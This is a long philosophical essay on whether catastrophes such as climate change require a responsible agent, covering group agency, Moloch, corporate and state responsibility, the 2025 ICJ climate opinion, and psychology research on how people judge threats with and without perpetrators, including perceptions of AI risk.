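In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have beliefs, or other states that represent how things are; desires, or other states that motivate it; and the ability to process both and act on them. *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency* (2016) explains that List and Pettit regard these conditions as sufficient, so an agent needs neither a brain nor feelings. They think companies, governments, political parties and churches can be agents.

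A group qualifies as an agent only if its judgements are consistent, and majority voting doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the three directors of an oil company agree that the company should drill a well only if the well is safe and profitable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Should the company drill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
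| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but different majorities hold that the well is safe, that it is profitable and that the company shouldn't drill. The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and accepting what follows. The company then drills, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group can have a view of its own, even one that most of its members don't share.

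Daniel Dennett proposed a more relaxed test in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. The easiest way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it wants to win. Dennett thinks that anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs in the only sense that matters. He excludes a lectern, because people can already predict that it will stay where it is without assuming that it wants to.

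The two tests agree about companies and the climate, and come apart in between.

| System | List and Pettit's conditions | Does the intentional stance help? |
|---|---|---|
| A corporation | Meets them, through its board, accounts and staff | Yes |
| A state | Mostly meets them | Yes, unless its branches act at cross purposes |
| The world market | Does not meet them | Sometimes, but it fails in collective traps |
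| Biological evolution | Does not meet them | Often, in explaining what organs are for |
| The climate | Does not meet them | No |

Like the lectern, the climate is no easier to predict if we treat it as having desires. A forecaster who imagined that a hurricane wanted to reach Florida would still need physics to predict its path, and the imagined desire would add nothing to the prediction.

Evolution is a better candidate. Biologists often learn what an organ does by asking what a clever designer would have used it for, and Dennett defends the practice. But natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring now, even if they will eventually drive the species extinct, and no part of the process represents where it is going.

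Only the people and firms in the world market have beliefs and preferences, although the market can look as if it knows things because prices carry a lot of information. When oil becomes scarce, the price rises, and individual drivers buy smaller cars and drillers look for new wells. The intentional stance also makes the wrong prediction in the cases that matter here. If the hundred states formed a single agent that wanted what its members want, it would choose zero for everyone over −90 for everyone, but the states end up at −90. Saying that the system wanted −90 all along would fix the prediction, but nobody could have known that without first working out the result from the individual states' incentives.

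So the hundred states are trapped in the game partly because they do not together form an agent. If they could form a common judgement and act on it, as a company does, they would escape.

### A dilemma for the agent clause

If agency requires what List and Pettit say it does, the market, evolution and the climate are not agents. Companies and states are agents on this account, but hardly any of them aim to cause a catastrophe. Appealing to systems therefore doesn't help, because a definition that requires malice would still exclude climate change and the production web.

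Suppose instead that agency requires very little, as in the broad usage on which a strong acid is an agent because it changes other things. The market now counts, and so does the asteroid. A clause that merely requires an agent as the source excludes nothing at all on this usage, which makes it pointless to add. (The causal clause, in its ordinary form, already covers climate change without any of this.)

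A defender of the clause needs a criterion that distinguishes the market from the asteroid. One candidate is the tendency to reach the same end from different starting points and despite interference. A thermostat has this tendency, and so do Critch's agent-agnostic processes, though Critch declines to call them agents. An asteroid lacks this tendency, since it doesn't correct its path if a spacecraft nudges it off course.

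The line between agents and other systems falls in roughly the right place, but some unlikely systems end up on the agent side. A marble in a bowl qualifies because it rolls back to the bottom wherever one puts it. The climate qualifies too, since a warmer planet radiates more heat into space, which tends to bring its temperature back into balance. If this makes the climate an agent, its aim is a stable temperature, and a runaway greenhouse effect would be a failure to achieve that aim.

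Even if the production web were an agent, it would not be aiming at extinction. It keeps returning to high output, whatever governments do to it, and human extinction is a side effect. A malice clause would therefore exclude it for the same reason that it excludes the firms. A knowledge clause would do no better, because a system can return to a steady state without knowing anything.

Another possible test of agency is whether a system can make a commitment and keep it. A company can sign a contract and a state can sign a treaty, but nobody can sign anything on behalf of the world market, although a tax will change what people in it do. This test is useful to campaigners who need to know whom to ask to stop. But it classes the market with the asteroid as a non-agent, as the demanding account did.

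### Moloch

Some writers describe a system as an agent while knowing that it isn't one. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) used the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice for situations in which people compete for one thing by giving up another that they also value. Suppose two delivery firms share a town's business equally, and one gains customers by cutting its drivers' rest breaks. The other firm then does the same, and each has half the business again, but all the drivers are exhausted.

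Alexander uses the god to answer the question of who keeps a system going if everybody hates it. He thinks that picturing the system as an agent makes it easier to notice how far it is from being one. He doesn't believe that a demon actually keeps it going.

This explains quite well why such systems last. People who look for a villain tend to replace a manager and leave the rules unchanged. A town that blames the first firm's manager might get him sacked, but his successor will face the same competitor and probably make the same choice.

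The image of Moloch wrongly suggests that someone receives the sacrifice and might accept a smaller one. In the hundred-state game, each state loses 90 and nobody gains what it loses. The name also covers traps that need different remedies, such as the hundred-state game and Alexander's electric-shock society. And picturing a god encourages people to look for a power that can defeat it, even where a smaller remedy could be enough, such as a law on rest breaks for the two delivery firms. Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a power strong enough to protect human values from competition, but this resembles Bostrom's singleton and carries the same danger.

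*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply to the essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and suggests that niceness might win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. The hundred-state game gives a rough check. A state in that game abstains only if it gives the others' losses more than one-eleventh of the weight it gives its own, so 5 per cent is too little. With 200 states the threshold would fall to about 4.5 per cent, and 5 per cent would be enough. So a little concern for others can break a trap, and more easily when there are more victims, provided that people's concern grows with the number of victims, which it often doesn't.

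An EA Forum commenter on Alexander's essay concluded that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one", but this doesn't follow. Nobody wanted the drivers to be exhausted, but the first manager knew that they would be. *Notes on Moloch*, another reader's outline of the essay, lists Las Vegas among the things created by incentives rather than agents, since the city exploits a known bias in how people respond to rewards. Yet a casino owner who knows about that bias and buys slot machines because of it is an agent.

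### The hyperthreat

In *PLAN E*, Elizabeth Boulton (2022) asked what would happen if military strategists analysed climate change and other environmental damage as they would an enemy. She started from the philosopher Timothy Morton's idea of a "hyperobject", something so large and diffuse that people can't perceive the whole of it. She calls a hyperobject with "warlike destructive capabilities" a "hyperthreat". Because it is so diffuse, people find it hard to see the scale of the destruction or to say who is responsible for what she calls its "hostile actions".

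Boulton then analysed the hyperthreat using a version of the process that armed forces use to plan a campaign. One step is to find a centre of gravity, the thing on which success depends. She decided that humanity's was its "deep frames", the mostly unconscious assumptions through which people see the world. On this view, if people go on thinking of threats as enemy armies, they won't mobilise against anything else.

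Boulton's concept covers deaths that no enemy intended, which the usual vocabulary of security leaves out. She draws on Rob Nixon's idea of "slow violence", in which people die over years because someone has ruined their water or soil. She concludes that security theorists need to revise their ideas of culpability and hostile intent.

But "hostile" is the wrong word for a flood. A rising sea doesn't wait until the engineers are asleep, and it can't lose heart or negotiate. Much of the hyperthreat's strength comes from the power stations, farms and cars of the people who are supposed to be fighting it, so a war against it would largely consist of changing how its own soldiers live. (Whether the language of war makes people more willing to do this is a question about audiences, and the concept could be useful to a speaker even if it described the climate badly.)

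Boulton's research included studies of genocide and hate crimes, and she found that talking about threats was most dangerous when people attached a threat to a particular group. She therefore focuses on harmful actions and refuses to label anyone a threat. This rule is humane and protects coal miners from being treated as enemy troops, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which people should be made to stop.

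### Kemp's agents of doom

In *The National Security Risks We're Not Prepared For*, Hagens introduced an interview with the security expert Rod Schoonover about "actorless threats" such as an unstable climate and fragile supply chains. A reader commented that "these threats are not actorless" and that surely we had only ourselves to blame.

Luke Kemp, the Cambridge researcher and co-author of *Climate Endgame* and *Democratising Risk*, would accept the first half of that reply and reject the second. He blames "agents of doom". In an interview in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he says that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI come from "a very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups", such as the fossil fuel industry, big technology companies and the military-industrial complex. He insists that neither humanity as a whole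 nor human nature is the cause. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Kemp has worked, summarises his view of the common source as "secretive, unchecked, power".

Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) describes how this developed. According to its publisher, Penguin, people lived for most of the human past in fluid, egalitarian groups that prevented anyone from ruling permanently. About 12,000 years ago they began to depend on food that others could seize, such as stored grain. Small groups with better weapons took control of it, and inequality in resources became inequality in power. Kemp told Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification (2025), that settlements tend to start out equal, grow more hierarchical, and become unstable once the hierarchy is steep. In Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025) he lists some of the strains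 involved, including overexpanded empires, a depleted environment, rivalry within the elite and growing poverty below it.

If Kemp is right, calling a catastrophe impersonal could mislead people badly. They might conclude that it was like the weather, when a few hundred executives and officials had made the important decisions and could have decided differently.

His evidence is stronger for nuclear weapons than for fossil fuels. Very few people in each nuclear state could order the use of its weapons, and everyone else's consumer habits don't keep the missiles ready, whereas billions of people buy fossil fuels. The history also concerns societies whose collapse humanity survived, so it can't show by itself what would happen if a global society collapsed.

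Two features of Kemp's account bring it closer to the impersonal view than its tone suggests. First, he compares corporations to psychopaths, and a psychopath in the everyday sense is someone who doesn't care whom he hurts. An oil company that doesn't care about the climate still satisfies the knowledge clause but fails the malice clause. Second, Kemp traces such powerful groups to a process that nobody planned. Grain is easy to steal, weapons make stealing it easier, and power "tends to beget more power". This process helps to explain why agents like those causing the damage keep appearing.

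### How few producers?

The Carbon Majors database is a starting point for identifying who is responsible for climate change. It traces emissions to the companies and states that extract fossil fuels and make cement. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes more than half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 to 32 companies, down from 38 five years earlier. 178 producers account for 70 per cent of all such emissions since the start of the Industrial Revolution, and 22 of them account for over a third of the total.

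If one counts producers and not drivers, a danger that seemed to involve nearly everyone begins to look like one that involves a few dozen boards. Thirty-two chairmen could negotiate with each other far more easily than eight billion consumers could.

State-owned companies on the list accounted for over half of global fossil emissions in 2024, and investor-owned companies for 23.7 per cent. Saudi Aramco had the largest share, at 4.3 per cent, followed by Coal India, while ExxonMobil had about 1.6 per cent. Governments therefore own much of the "fossil fuel industry", and some of them sell coal to power stations in countries where many people are poor. The list has shrunk partly because of mergers, which turn two entries into one without in themselves reducing emissions.

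The method of assigning emissions matters even more. Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions in the database come from customers burning what the producers sold. If the same proportion held for the 32 largest companies, their own operations would account for only about a twentieth of global fossil emissions. The database counts emissions from a commuter's petrol in the producer's total, while a researcher studying households would count them in the commuter's.

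Neither is mistaken. The fire would not have happened without both the producer, who supplied the petrol, and the commuter, who burned it. Holding one person more responsible doesn't make the others less responsible. For example, if two burglars need each other to lift a safe, each is fully guilty of stealing it.

Unlike commuters, producers may also work to keep the trap in place. InfluenceMap, which campaigns on climate policy and awards its own grades, has scored nine of the ten largest investor-owned producers on their lobbying. None gets better than a C, and five get a D or worse. InfluenceMap also reports that more than 80 countries tried in November 2025 to agree on a route away from fossil fuels, but failed because governments including those of Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India opposed it. Some players in the real world therefore work to stop anyone from changing the payoffs,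 which the hundred-state game takes as given. This is the best evidence for Kemp's view, and an account of climate change that mentioned only incentives would leave it out.

### What the court said about states

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, gave its opinion on what states must do about climate change and what follows if they don't. Advisory opinions don't bind states as judgments do, but they carry weight with other courts. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) is relevant here because several states had argued, in effect, that climate change was too impersonal for anyone to be responsible.

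The judges agreed that the danger comes from the sum of all emissions over time, not from any particular activity, and that one state's share may be hard to identify. But they held that this does not excuse any state from its duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. The duty requires "due diligence", which means taking the measures one could reasonably expect of a state with its knowledge and means. The standard is stricter when the possible harm is more likely or more serious.

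On this account, a state does wrong by breaching its duty, not simply by emitting carbon dioxide. It might do so by granting licences to explore for oil, subsidising fossil fuels, or failing to regulate private companies. The court holds a state responsible for its own failure to regulate, even if it neither burned the coal nor owned the company that did.

The court held that an injured state seeking compensation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. It rejected some participants' claim that nobody could ever prove that one state's conduct caused another's losses, and it also refused others' request to presume causation. The injured state must first connect an event such as a flood or a drought with climate change, which science can often do. It must then connect the damage with a particular state, which depends on the case. Foster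 (2025), a law professor at Auckland, thinks this outlines a way to prove causation. The court called the causal link more tenuous than in cases of local pollution, so proof may be difficult.

The amount of carbon a country has emitted is also a poor measure of its guilt. Slaughter and May, in *ICJ advisory opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, report that Judge Georg Nolte stressed in a separate declaration that science can't determine the extent of a state's wrongdoing. A country that emitted most of its carbon before 1900, when hardly anyone understood the danger, may have contributed as much warming as one that emitted the same amount after 1990, but it would be strange to blame them equally.

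The judges called climate change an "existential problem of planetary proportions" and described it as self-inflicted. They were not using Bostrom's or Ord's definition, but they evidently saw no difficulty in calling a danger existential, denying that any single actor produces it, and holding particular states to account, all in the same document.

### The Sunday driver and the problem of many hands

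States are few and powerful, and it is much less clear what a single person answers for. In 2005 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined driving a car that uses a lot of fuel on a Sunday, just for fun. He went through the moral principles that might forbid the drive and found that none did. Global warming will happen without the drive, which is nowhere near enough to cause it. He could find no one who would be worse off because of it.

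In an obvious counterexample, five people are pushing an occupied car over a cliff, and three would be enough. A sixth who joins in makes no difference to the result but still helps to kill the passenger. Sinnott-Armstrong replied that the sixth person intends the harm and does something unusual, while the Sunday driver does neither. He used intention to help decide whom to hold responsible, and didn't suggest that global warming was any less serious because nobody intended it.

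One reply to him appeals to probability. In the version of the hundred-state game with an unknown threshold, any one state's use of the technology probably won't be the use that ruins everyone, but on average it harms the others far more than it benefits that state. An act can therefore do great expected harm even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the catastrophe. The expected harm from one afternoon's drive is tiny, but so is the pleasure, and it isn't obvious which is greater.

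Sinnott-Armstrong still thought that governments had a duty to fix the problem and that citizens had a duty to press them to act. This fits the court's opinion fairly well, since the court also put the main burden on governments. It also fits Kemp's view of the drivers. They would disagree more about an executive who lobbied against a fuel tax, since the executive has thousands of times more influence on the outcome than one motorist.

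When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find anyone who deserves blame in proportion to it. Writing about public officials in 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. It can arise even among three people, as on the oil company's board. Suppose the well leaks and covers the beach in oil. Each director has a partial excuse. Director B says he voted to call the well safe but never thought the company should drill. Director C says she warned that it was unsafe. Director A, the only one who wanted to drill, sincerely believed there was no danger.

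Where the group is an agent, one can blame the group. The company had the evidence, adopted a procedure and acted, so it can pay for the damage, and its directors can be held responsible for choosing a procedure that ignored C's warning. The world market is not an agent, so nobody can fine it. But even without a group agent, one can blame individuals if they had a duty to create one. Suppose a swimmer is drowning and only a chain of five bathers can reach him. The crowd on the beach is not an agent, but if they all stay on their towels, one can fairly blame each of them for not standing up and shouting to the others.

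The court found a duty much like this one. States must limit their own emissions and also make good-faith efforts to reach some form of collective action. A state that cut its own emissions but blocked every treaty could therefore still be in breach.

Another way to deal with the problem of many hands is to make each contributor pay for its share of the harm. A Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, sued the German energy company RWE over the danger to his community from melting glaciers. RWE accounts for about 0.4 per cent of historical emissions in the Carbon Majors database. A German court dismissed the case in May 2025 but, according to InfluenceMap, recognised that companies could in principle be liable for harm of this kind. A polluter that caused 0.4 per cent of the damage could pay that share of the cost, without anyone having to show that it caused all the damage.

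### Blame without malice

Kemp's own work shows that blaming people for a catastrophe doesn't require an agent clause in its definition. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) asks both how likely extinction is and who is responsible for the ecological crisis. Kemp dislikes the standard definitions of "existential" and finds it unhelpful to ask whether climate change is an existential threat. He adopts definitions from *Climate Endgame*, which measure catastrophes by deaths and disruption. Under these definitions, an asteroid and an oil company that killed the same number of people would be classified the same way, but Kemp still blames oil companies.

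Most of the blame in question is for negligence or recklessness, and courts have long had ways to assess these without looking for ill will. In an American case of 1947 about a barge that had broken loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Intent appears nowhere in the formula. The laboratory manager who leaves a faulty air filter in place may be a kind man who hopes with all his heart that nothing will escape. If a new filter is cheap and the microbe is deadly, he is negligent anyway.

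When everyone could die, even very small probabilities matter. A filter that reduced the chance of a leak fatal to all humanity by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation. The court's rule that diligence must increase with the seriousness of the possible harm also gives weight to small probabilities. Someone who handles dangers on this scale can be seriously at fault for a lapse that would be forgivable if less were at stake.

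A person can also be malicious without being dangerous. Someone who tries to destroy the world by casting spells is extremely malicious but poses no existential risk. A laboratory worker can pose some, even while meaning well.

Liability is poorly suited to existential catastrophes because it usually works by making people pay afterwards. After an extinction there would be no claimant, no judge and nobody to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to prevent one. The International Court of Justice, however, requires proof that a breach caused damage only when it awards reparation, not when it decides whether a state is responsible. A state that fails in its duty has therefore committed a wrong, and is obliged to stop, even before anyone has shown that the failure did any harm.

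## How people judge threats with and without a perpetrator

A court can hold a state responsible for its emissions whether or not the state intended harm, but the public may be less interested in a danger that has no perpetrator. If so, a catastrophe that nobody intends could be harder to prevent than an attack that would do the same damage. Psychologists can't create an existential catastrophe to study, so most of the evidence comes from smaller harms, such as oil spills, and from surveys during a real crisis.

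### Harm from people and harm from nature

The simplest experiments describe the same damage and change only its cause. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993) asked respondents what they would pay to prevent or remedy threats to public health or the environment. The researchers attributed the threats either to people or to nature. Respondents offered significantly more when people had caused the harm, "though the effect was not large".

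The larger sums for harm caused by people are best taken as a sign that respondents felt more strongly about it, not as reliable forecasts of what they would pay. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, argued that such answers express feelings about an issue on a scale that happens to be in dollars. In one study they describe, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged public issues from a list of 37, each using one of four measures. The ranking by willingness to pay correlated at 0.76 with the ranking by importance and 0.84 with the ranking by political support, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

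*Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) similarly found in four experiments that people judged the same bad outcome more harshly if humans had caused it. In one description, oil leaks from a platform into the sea, and in another it seeps naturally through cracks in the rock, but both end with more than 1,200 dead birds (reproduced in a presentation, Siegrist, 2018). People's feelings statistically accounted for the whole difference in their judgements.

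Nobody in either description wants the birds to die. The leak could be an accident, so the experiment shows that human causation can make a harm seem worse even without malice. In the terms used earlier, it compares cases that meet the causal clause with cases that don't. Climate change meets the clause, as the oil platform case does, so this effect should make people more concerned about it.

Siegrist and Sütterlin regard the difference as a bias, because the same number of birds die. A regulator can close a platform but not a crack in the seabed, which could justify responding to the two leaks differently, but it wouldn't make the deaths any worse. Siegrist and Sütterlin also found that people given identical information about risk judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power. Since people build both, feelings about a hazard evidently depend on more than whether humans are responsible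 for it.

The effect has also appeared in a field experiment in the Netherlands. *The Effect of Varying the Causes of Environmental Problems* (Bulte et al., 2005) reports that people would pay significantly more to correct problems caused by humans than problems caused by nature, which it calls the "outrage effect". The experiment did not support a second hypothesis, that moral responsibility matters.

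### Looking for someone to blame

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner suggested that people think of a moral wrong as involving two parties, one who acts and one who suffers. When people see suffering but no one who caused it, they tend to look for a culprit. In an experiment Gray and Wegner described in a 2010 article on why people blame God for pain, participants read about a family picnicking in a valley when the water suddenly rose. In some versions the flood only ruined lunch, and in others the family drowned. Some readers learned that a dam worker had caused the flood, and others got no explanation. Readers were most inclined to hold God responsible when the family died and the story included no human culprit.

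This suggests that people may respond to an impersonal disaster by inventing a perpetrator rather than with indifference, as some did during the COVID-19 pandemic when they blamed mobile phone masts. This habit may partly explain the appeal of Moloch and the hyperthreat. But the readers were explaining a flood that had already happened, and people who look for a culprit after a disaster might still ignore a warning beforehand.

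Intention also affects how harshly people judge an action. In 2002, Royzman and Baron found that people consider harm caused as a by-product, such as a farmer's rat poison also killing a neighbour's dog, more moral than direct harm, such as the farmer shooting the dog. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* describes two preregistered replications, one with 46 students in Hong Kong and one with 314 Americans online. Both found the same preference, with an effect of just under half a standard deviation, which was weaker than in the original study.

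People probably judge a commuter less severely than a poisoner, because emissions do harm as a by-product. But they may fear warming just as much as if someone were causing it on purpose. A person can forgive drivers for their emissions and still want the government to build a sea wall.

### Gilbert's hypothesis about climate change

In a 2006 *Los Angeles Times* essay, the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that climate change fails to alarm people because it lacks four features that human brains evolved to notice. It has no hostile mind behind it, doesn't offend people's moral sense, threatens the future more than the present, and happens gradually. On his account, people respond much more strongly to terrorism because it has all four features.

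The hypothesis is plausible, but comparing climate change with terrorism can't show which of the four features matters if one danger has them all and the other has none. The experiments about bird deaths don't help much, because they compared harm caused by people with harm caused by nature, and people cause climate change.

COVID-19 is a better comparison because it had only some of the features. It arrived suddenly and killed people at once, but the virus had no intentions. Governments closed schools and borders anyway, and most people stayed at home. A threat can therefore alarm people without a hostile mind behind it, although a hostile mind might increase the alarm. The pandemic does not rule out Gilbert's other explanation, that climate change is too slow and too distant to alarm people.

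Surveys give that explanation only partial support. *Credible Threat* (2020) found that people saw coronavirus and climate change as similar in many ways. For both, people who perceived a greater threat were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce it, even after allowing for their politics and moral concerns. The role of immediacy was unclear.

Gilbert could reply that it is easy to say in a survey that climate change is serious. His hypothesis is about what makes people act, and people may sincerely worry about the climate for years without changing how they vote or travel. But this reply makes the hypothesis harder to test, because people have other reasons not to act, such as the cost of a new boiler.

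### Skynet as a charismatic threat

If a hostile mind draws attention to a threat, people might pay too much attention to fictional dangers. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) make this argument about Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They apply the sociologist Max Weber's concept of charisma to threats. Weber used it for people whom others treat as having exceptional or superhuman powers. Agar and Vilaça compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which gets far more attention from conservationists' supporters than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

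Agar and Vilaça then rely on the psychologist Elke Weber's claim that people have a "finite pool of worry". If the pool can't grow, more worry about one danger leaves less for the others. They conclude that people risk worrying too much about a machine like Skynet and too little about climate change, which lacks charisma.

To explain what "too much" means, they distinguish two kinds of cause for a change in worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger, such as a scientific report that warming is doing damage faster than expected. An extrinsic cause changes how much people worry without giving them evidence. *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus infects most of humanity, is an extrinsic cause. A study showing that the fungus had begun to infect mice would be an intrinsic one.

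The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that people worry too much about AI. Agar and Vilaça say they haven't estimated how likely an unfriendly superintelligence is, and without an estimate nobody can say how much worry is right. If people had worried too little before, the films might have moved them closer to the right amount by accident. Agar and Vilaça accept this possibility for climate change, mentioning a referee's suggestion that *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about a sudden ice age that scientists don't take seriously, brought concern about the climate closer to the right level. They also allow that ChatGPT was an intrinsic reason to worry a little more about AI. Evidence of what AI systems have done since Agar and Vilaça wrote in early 2025 would also be an intrinsic reason.

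Their examples also show that a threat can be charismatic without being an agent. Neither the fungus in *The Last of Us* nor the ice age in *The Day After Tomorrow* has plans. They suggest that cancer has charisma too, citing a bestselling "biography" of the disease. Spectacle and a good story seem to matter at least as much as a hostile mind. On their account, climate change lacks drama for people in rich countries, who so far mostly experience it as bad weather while poorer people suffer the worst of it.

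### Is worry finite?

The argument depends on people having a finite pool of worry, and COVID-19 gave researchers an unusually good chance to test that idea. If months of news about the pandemic didn't displace concern about the climate, a series of science-fiction films probably wouldn't either.

*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers didn't change significantly on three of four measures of how serious climate change was. The average on the fourth, which asked about the respondent and their family, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale (0.09 standard deviations). People became very slightly more likely to believe that climate change was real and that humans caused it.

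The researchers also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the United Kingdom, 43 per cent chose COVID-19 and 42 per cent chose climate change, but for the world as a whole, 33 per cent chose COVID-19 and 55 per cent chose climate change. The words "to the future" probably favoured climate change, the slower danger. Even so, these are striking answers from people who had spent three months in lockdown.

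Attention to climate change, however, fell early in the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues counted words in almost 124 million British tweets and found that the share mentioning "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Extra tweets about the virus explain only a small part of the drop. The word "covid" appeared in about 1.5 per cent of tweets, so if people had kept tweeting about the climate as much as before, its share would have fallen only to about 0.143 per cent.

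*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern with different data. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change, but their worry about climate change didn't fall. Elke Weber was one of the researchers, and the paper states that no conclusive evidence for her hypothesis existed. An earlier poster by Sisco (2020) describes data from six cities, including about 20,000 survey responses and 17.6 million tweets. It also reports that terrorism lost attention in the same way. Terrorism has a perpetrator and the virus had none, so having a perpetrator was not enough to hold attention.

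Other evidence is more favourable to the finite pool hypothesis. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, though this again measures attention. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that tweets about climate change also expressed less fear and anxiety during surges of COVID-19. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. People may have become less worried about the climate, or the most anxious people may have been tweeting about the virus, leaving calmer ones to discuss the climate. A review, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed and mentions research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

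Agar and Vilaça could restate their argument in terms of attention, and the passage they quote from Weber is about attention rather than worry. A newspaper has only one front page, and a parliamentary committee that spends an hour on killer robots can't spend that hour on flood defences. University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which directing people's attention to a danger a few times, for a few seconds each, made it seem like a bigger threat. A loss of attention could therefore eventually reduce concern, even if it hadn't done so by the summer of 2020.

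The university also cites a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who named climate change as the country's most important problem fell from 5 to 2 per cent. But people can name a new problem as the most important without becoming less worried about the old one, so the poll doesn't show that worry is finite.

### Do warnings about extinction hide present harms?

Agar and Vilaça also fear that Skynet draws attention away from less dramatic problems with AI, such as lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested a version of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read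 nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how great their impact would be, depending on the experiment.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If these headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how the ratings differed from the control group's. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

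| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

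Only one of the seven differences is in the direction the distraction theory predicts. It is the largest of the seven, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 new participants. Their title is slightly stronger than this result supports, although they say in the text that the findings on impact were mixed.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong commentary, cites the experiments as evidence that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. The first row of the table fits this view, but the effect was weaker in the third experiment and no longer significant after adjustment. The safer conclusion is that reading about extinction has little effect on concern about present harms, at least over a few minutes. Years of films and news coverage might have effects that five headlines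 don't, and the experiments didn't measure how newspapers or legislatures divide their time.

### A hostile machine or a gradual loss of control

The most useful experiment on agency would compare a hostile AI with a harmful process that nobody intends. Hoes and Gilardi instead compared catastrophic risks with immediate ones, so the harms their groups read about differed in size and timing as well as cause.

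*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. It argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. It reports that concern rises when messages describe more personal harms, such as losing a job, damaged relationships or poor mental health. The researchers work for organisations that run campaigns or try to influence policy, so they have a practical interest in the answer, but also a reason to get it right.

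A story about losing a job to software doesn't need a villain. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, a message can therefore become more effective by becoming more personal, even if it loses a dramatic villain. That counts against the idea that people care about a threat only when it has a perpetrator, but it doesn't show what effect adding a perpetrator would have if everything else stayed the same.

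A cleaner test would describe the same outcome, with the same date and probability, in three versions. In the first, an AI hates humans and takes control from them. In the second, it takes control because humans are in its way. In the third, people gradually hand over control to many competing systems. Researchers would then ask participants how worried they were, and whether they would support a particular law or give up part of their payment for taking part. They would also have to check that participants still believed the stated probability, because those who found the third version more realistic might worry more about it for that reason.

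### Alarm and the definition

The limited evidence suggests that a speaker can increase concern a little by pointing out that people cause a danger. People do cause climate change, and a speaker can also name companies that lobby against remedies without inventing an enemy. This approach doesn't work for a supervolcano, which nobody causes. Portraying AI as Skynet may win attention, but it could also mislead people into looking for hostility, and they might then be reassured by a dangerous machine that is polite.

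Suppose a future experiment finds that people would pay ten times as much to stop an attack as to stop an equally likely and equally deadly accident. Campaigners would learn that accidents need more explaining, but researchers would have no reason to remove the accident from a list of existential risks, because it would still kill everyone.

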